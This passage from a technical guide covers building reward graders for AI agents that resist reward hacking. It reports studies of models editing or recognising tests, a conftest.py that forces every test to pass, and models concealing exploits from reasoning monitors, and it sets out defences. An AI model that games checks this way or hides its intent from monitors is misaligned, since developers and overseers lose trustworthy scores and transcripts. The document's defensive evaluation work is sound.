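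No formula for combining checks can make a grader safe on its own. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Removing the agent's access to the answer key is one way to limit the policies.

### Putting the grader out of reach

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the test files cut successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' success on the original, solvable tasks, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Giving the models read-only access to the tests, and replacing the test files with the originals before scoring, restored their performance on those tasks. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited the tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that recognised the tests.

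A designer can get most of both benefits by showing the agent some tests and scoring it on others. Code that returns a stored answer for one visible input normally fails on a different input. Vaid recommends marking shared work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would also have kept the false approvals out of the team record. Hidden tests need to follow from the instructions, or they will reject valid work.

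Held-out tests don't catch an agent that recovers the original solution, since the recovered code is correct. The code Composer recovered from leftover caches and bytecode would have passed any fair test. The remedy is to remove traces of the solution from the environment, as Cursor did with the git history on SWE-bench Pro. To protect the score, the grader should also run after the episode, in a process the agent can't reach, with its own copies of the tests and the answer key.

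Designers can also plant impossible tasks. The grader for one version of the customer table could expect "91" when the correct total is 90. An agent that answers correctly would fail, so one that passes has probably found the answer key. Designers should keep these episodes out of the training data, where they would reward the exploit they are meant to detect.

### Scoring every episode

Cursor's fix for broken tool calls suggests a general rule that an episode the agent made impossible to score should earn no more than an honest failure. If an honest failure earns −1 and a broken call earns 0, the agent still gains by breaking the call, even though the trainer now counts it.

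If the developer repeats an interrupted task until it produces a score, the agent gains nothing by causing the interruption. Recording how often the system discards episodes at each difficulty level also helps. If discards cluster on tasks the model usually fails, the agent may be causing them. The same check would be useful in training systems that cancel slow episodes, like the one for T1, because an agent could learn to run slowly on tasks it is likely to fail.

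A single broken tool call has little influence on the reward of a long episode. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction that targeted the faulty turn without changing the reward for the whole episode. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and calculated the model's probabilities with the reminder in place. It then trained the model, without the reminder, towards those probabilities for that turn only.

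### Instructions and an honest way out

Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems under a loose prompt, but on only 1% under a strict prompt to stop and explain any faulty test. With the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. The difference was much smaller on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

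Giving the agent a way to stop helped more on those tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the attempt by asking for human intervention, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, though it also raised average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

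These experiments tested models that had already been trained. During training, the option to stop needs its own reward, and Composer's questions show how that can go wrong. If stopping always earns more than an honest failure, the agent will stop whenever a task looks hard. A designer can avoid this by including some tasks with known faults and rewarding the agent for reporting a fault only on those tasks.

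Warnings from other agents also reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In Vaid's experiments, when the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

### Reading transcripts without grading the reasoning

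Cursor found Composer 2.5's exploits with monitoring agents, so reading transcripts can catch what tests miss. Zhong and colleagues tested this approach with Claude models, which flagged 86–89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that behaviour contradicting the instructions was for "backward compatibility".

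At those detection rates, a penalty would have to be large to deter exploits. By the same rule as for destructive actions, it would have to exceed about 1.2 to 1.9 for an exploit that raises the chance of success from 20% to 100%. Training on the monitor's verdicts also favours exploits that the monitor misses.

The risk is greater when the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. To estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, Google examined a small existing run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of exploits that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

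If those features track the number of exploits, there were about 126 exploits at the end for every 100 at the start. Exploits the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to about 80. The 61% drop therefore greatly exaggerates the improvement, and anyone judging the run by what the model said would have thought it succeeded.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, which is a reason not to penalise what a model writes there, though the evidence is only one pair of runs. Vaid cites a similar result from earlier work by Baker and colleagues. When the training reward included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, strongly optimised agents kept exploiting their tasks but hid their intent.

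A model's reasoning can become uninformative even if it is never penalised. According to Vaid, other researchers found that models can learn to conceal exploits even when training penalises only their final actions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* reports concealment without any training objective that called for it. The reasoning hid or disguised exploits about 30% of the time for two Qwen models and nearly always for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A monitor should therefore read the code and tool calls as well as the reasoning. The developer should also keep some of the monitor's findings out of the reward so that they remain an independent check.

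### Correcting the reward after discovery

Cursor treats each exploit as a bug report, and its two fixes show that a developer can correct a reward while training continues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this approach some theoretical support. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. By the looser definition, the repaired reward is then no longer hackable, but it may still contain exploits that lower true reward by less than the rest of training raises it.

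Correcting the reward doesn't immediately remove an exploit the model has already learned. Suppose the model uses an exploit in 95% of attempts when the developer closes it. In about 66% of GRPO groups of eight, every attempt will still use it ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). All eight now earn 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread may be quicker than training the exploit away.

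The developer should also rescore old episodes with the corrected grader before using them again. Otherwise, exploits that the old grader accepted can remain in shared memory, example solutions or the next model's training data.

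## A complete grader, built and tested on paper

The grader below combines partial credit, a loop penalty and a damage penalty for the customer table. It is for the version of the environment that includes the tool for splitting merged pairs.

```python
def grade(start, final, calls, D):
    merged   = pairs_merged(final) / 10
    report   = final.report_total == 90
    complete = merged == 1 and report
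    base     = 0.6 * merged + 0.2 * report + 0.2 * complete

    loops    = min(0.01 * repeated_calls(calls), 0.10)
    damage   = D if sound_records_changed(start, final) else 0
    reward   = base - loops - damage

    P = 0.10 + D                     # largest possible penalty
    return (reward + P) / (1 + P)    # score from 0 to 1
```

The function `pairs_merged` counts a pair when exactly one of its two records remains, under either old customer number, with the right fields. `repeated_calls` counts the calls that the exact loop test flags. `sound_records_changed` compares, field by field, the other 80 records with the copies from the reset. The last line is the rescaling that avoids a floor at 0. The designer still has to choose $D$, the penalty for damage.

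### Six episodes scored by hand

The agent that merges five pairs and writes no report has a base of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and no penalties to subtract. If $D$ is 0.5, the largest possible penalty is 0.6, and the score is $(0.30+0.60)/1.60 = 0.56$. The table gives the same calculation for six episodes and two values of $D$.

| Episode | Base | Penalties | Score, $D=0.5$ | Score, $D=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
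| Clean success | 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success with five repeated calls | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Five pairs merged, no report | 0.30 | none | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| No action | 0 | none | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Everything done, but sound records changed | 1.00 | $D$ | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| One pair merged and split over and over, ending merged | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the agent merges the same pair twenty times. Nearly all of its calls are repeats, so its loop penalty reaches the cap.

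### Choosing the damage penalty by ranking episodes

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent that damaged intact records scores higher (0.69) than the one that did half the job without damage (0.56). Most companies would prefer the second agent, because somebody can finish its work the next day. If the six episodes formed a GRPO group, the damaging one would get an advantage of +0.12, so training would make the damage slightly more likely. Raising the penalty to $D=1.2$ changes that advantage to −1.12.

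It's easier to choose $D$ by deciding on the ranking first and then solving for the penalty. Before rescaling, the damaging success earns $1-D$.

| The damaging success should rank below | Reward to stay under | Required penalty |
|---|---|---|
| five pairs merged, no report | 0.30 | $D > 0.7$ |
| doing nothing | 0 | $D > 1$ |
| every episode without damage, even one spent entirely on loops | −0.10 | $D > 1.1$ |

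A designer could choose 0.8 if they think a finished table with one wrong email address is still better than an untouched one. If the damage might be a deleted customer, 1.2 is safer.

The penalty also determines how sure an agent should be before it takes a risk. Suppose it has merged five pairs and only suspects the other five. Stopping there earns 0.30. If it merges the rest and writes the report, it earns 1 if its guesses are right and, say, $0.30-D$ if they are wrong. Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds

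$$\frac{D}{0.7+D}$$

That is 42% for $D=0.5$ and 63% for $D=1.2$. A company that wants its agent to be 90% sure before merging would need a penalty of 6.3, which is large enough to cause the GRPO problem described earlier.

The six episodes show two other weaknesses. Because $D$ is a fixed penalty, an agent that has damaged one record gets no further penalty for damaging the other 79. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for each further record would fix that, but it would add 0.79 to the largest possible penalty and raise the idle agent's score from 0.57 to 0.68.

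The loop penalty breaks a rule in Nitish's checklist that an agent making progress must always earn more than one doing nothing. One merged pair is worth 0.06, so an agent that merges a pair and repeats seven calls earns less than an idle agent. Early in training, when a model rarely merges more than one pair, that would teach it to quit. Lowering the penalty's cap to 0.05 would prevent this.

### Two numbers instead of one

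With $D=1.2$, the idle agent scores 0.57. The ranking is right, but a reader who sees 0.57 will assume the agent did more than half the work. The reported score and the training reward should therefore be separate numbers.

Training can use `reward` unchanged, including its negative values, because rescaling makes no difference to plain GRPO. For the report, the designer can use the base with a gate that sets it to 0 if the agent changes any sound record. The six episodes then score 1, 1, 0.30, 0, 0 and 0.06. The OpenEnv brief permits using different scores for training and reporting because it treats the grader and the reward function as separate requirements.

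The gated score has a weakness too, because it gives 0 to both the idle agent and the damaging one. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites the same complaint about current web-agent graders, which give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. So the developer should publish the share of episodes in which the agent causes damage next to the average score.

### Tests to run before use

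The six episodes test the formula, assuming that the code measures what it should. Each test below runs the real grader on behaviour whose correct result the designer already knows. The expected rewards are for $D=1.2$, before rescaling.

| Test | Expected reward | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | an impossible task or a wrongly configured grader |
| Other valid solutions | 1 each | checks tied to one way of doing the task |
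| Idle agent | 0 | credit for the starting state, or a grader that never ran |
| Random agent | about −0.9 on average | damage that the grader misses, or credit for luck |
| Agent told to get a high score without doing the task | 0 or less | an exploit |
| Log of every component | each component responds only to what it measures | faults hidden in the total |

None of this replaces the replay test.

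### Known solutions

A reference solution is a script or a recorded episode that does the task correctly. Anthropic recommends one for every task, because it proves that the task is solvable and the grader is set up correctly. For the customer table, the reference solution is the perfect 17-step episode.

Running known solutions can also reveal that a task is too easy. Zhu and colleagues did this with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent has to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. In mock runs, agents passed this check suspiciously often. They were on the same network as the server and could contact it directly, without attacking the application. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%.

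Testing the grader on one reference solution can't show whether it accepts other correct solutions. The customer grader also needs at least one test episode in which the agent keeps the higher customer number in every pair, and one in which it does the merges by hand in 27 steps. In a third, the agent should reread each page after changing it, to confirm that the loop detector doesn't flag useful checks as loops. All three episodes should score exactly 1.

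The designer should also spoil a correct solution in small ways and check that the reward falls. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* without calling any model. The official τ-bench grader gave 1 to a successful episode they replayed, and 0 when they corrupted a database entry or the answer. For GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, they tried five types of answer. The grader accepted all five correct answers and all five with harmless formatting changes, and rejected five plausible invented answers. The samples are small, but such tests take seconds and check whether a grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

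Checking a grader against many known solutions can still miss errors. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, checked its graders against recordings of people doing the tasks, but a final review of every task led to more corrections and the removal of seven tasks.

### Idle and random agents

An idle agent does nothing useful, so any score it gets comes from the environment or the grader. Zhu and colleagues report that doing nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. They also describe an agent that prints the entire database, which passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes come from tasks where the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text, which a printout of the whole database always contains.

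Model judges can make the same mistake. In pilot runs of *OmniStepBench* (2026), a judge gave points to empty outputs and to runs that were missing required files. The benchmark now uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores, and a judge from a different model family sets a score to zero if the evidence doesn't support it.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats any task as faulty if an agent that gives empty responses scores above zero. This is a good rule for the customer table as long as the designer applies it to the reported score, because the rescaled score is designed to give an idle agent 0.57.

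The rule is harder to apply where doing nothing can be correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench partly because it has many tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. For such tasks, the designer can require a reply that gives the correct reason for refusing, or use matched pairs, as with the deletion tasks. An idle agent still passes half of the paired tasks, so its result should be reported next to the published scores.

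The designer should run two idle agents, one that calls the finish tool at once and one that never calls it. The second checks that the grader runs even when the agent never finishes. In τ-bench, the grader runs only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer ends it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that many episodes of a general-purpose agent on a public leaderboard had ended without either, so they were never graded. Replaying that agent's actions and grading the results raised its accuracy on 41 airline tasks from 0.30 to 0.43, so much of its apparent weakness came from missing grades. A rival agent's accuracy barely changed, because the grader had already scored its episodes.

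A random agent, which picks one of the eight tools at each step and fills in the arguments at random, reaches states that no sensible agent would produce. Three of the tools (merge, edit and delete) can change the original table and one ends the episode, so about a quarter of its episodes end with the table unchanged. In most of the others it damages a sound record, so its average reward should be around −0.9.

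The interesting episodes are the roughly 3% in which it changes only the 20 duplicate records. It might delete both records of a pair, which removes a real customer from the table. The grader above doesn't penalise this, because `sound_records_changed` looks only at the other 80 records. The damage check should instead cover every change that the task doesn't permit:

```python
damage = D if unpermitted_changes(start, final) else 0
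```

Ten random episodes would probably miss this fault, but 200 would include about six examples of it. Running 200 episodes takes little time because no model is involved.

### An agent that only wants the score

The next test gives a capable agent the grader's source code and asks it to score as high as it can without merging any duplicates. It may use only the tools and information that an ordinary agent would have. With the grader above, the old shortcut of writing "90" and finishing still earns 0.20, more than the 0.18 for three correct merges.

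The report check has another fault. The task asks for the number of customers that remain, but an agent that merges five pairs and truthfully reports 95 gets no credit for its report, while one that falsely reports 90 does. Both problems disappear if the grader compares the report with the finished table and pays for it in proportion to the pairs merged:

```python
report = final.report_total == len(final.records)
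base   = 0.6 * merged + 0.2 * merged * report + 0.2 * complete
```

Writing "90" or "100" without doing any merges now earns nothing. Five merges with an honest report earn 0.40, and the scores of the six episodes stay the same.

Wang and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and can't alter the grader beforehand. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, the exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, they scored below 90%.

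On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit was a nine-line `conftest.py` file that changes every test result to a pass. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, loads files with this name automatically. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading but leaves other files the agent has created, so the added file is still there when the tests run. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had a similar flaw. Zhu and colleagues found that it kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files inside without the password and score 100%.

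These results show what a determined attacker with the source code can do. They don't measure how often ordinary agents cheat, though training can reinforce even a rare exploit.

The designer should repeat the test after every repair. When Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But a new search of the patched versions found other exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of patching and searching, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, and no small patch can separate the two.

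### Logging each component

A total can look reasonable while its parts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues show this with their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and submits the result. Its original grader was deterministic and awarded up to 100 points in six categories. They gave it an empty submission, one with 2,345 invented records and a correct one:

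| Component | Maximum | Empty | Invented | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Completeness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Efficiency | 15 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Observability | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 100 | 64.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The component scores show where the unearned credit came from. An empty file got full marks for completeness. The correctness check compared the number of records with the number the agent said it had submitted, but didn't check what the records contained. The robustness check gave credit for a log that mentioned retries. The gate for low correctness only halved the points for efficiency and observability, which took about 12 points off the empty submission's score.

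Repairing the grader didn't separate the models, because the software around them did the difficult work of retrying failed requests, removing the duplicates and submitting the result. A script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for both Kimi and Claude. When Zhang and colleagues graded the actual records but left this software in place, all seven models they tested still tied. Once the models had to do the work themselves, scores in a larger test of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. A simple script is therefore worth adding to the tests. If the customer environment had a tool that found and merged all duplicates in one call, a script that called it would score 1, and so would almost any model.

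According to Hugging Face, each OpenEnv rubric stores its latest result in `last_score`, and `named_rubrics()` lists all the components, so a developer can log them without changing the reward. For the customer table, the log should contain the share of pairs merged, the results of the report and damage checks, the number of repeats and the reason the episode ended.

The log remains useful during training. If the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the agent may be merging more pairs, or it may only have stopped repeating calls. If the report check passes much more often while the share of merged pairs stays the same, the agent has probably found a way to guess the total, and someone has to read the episodes to find out. Anthropic says it doesn't take evaluation scores at face value until a person has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts.
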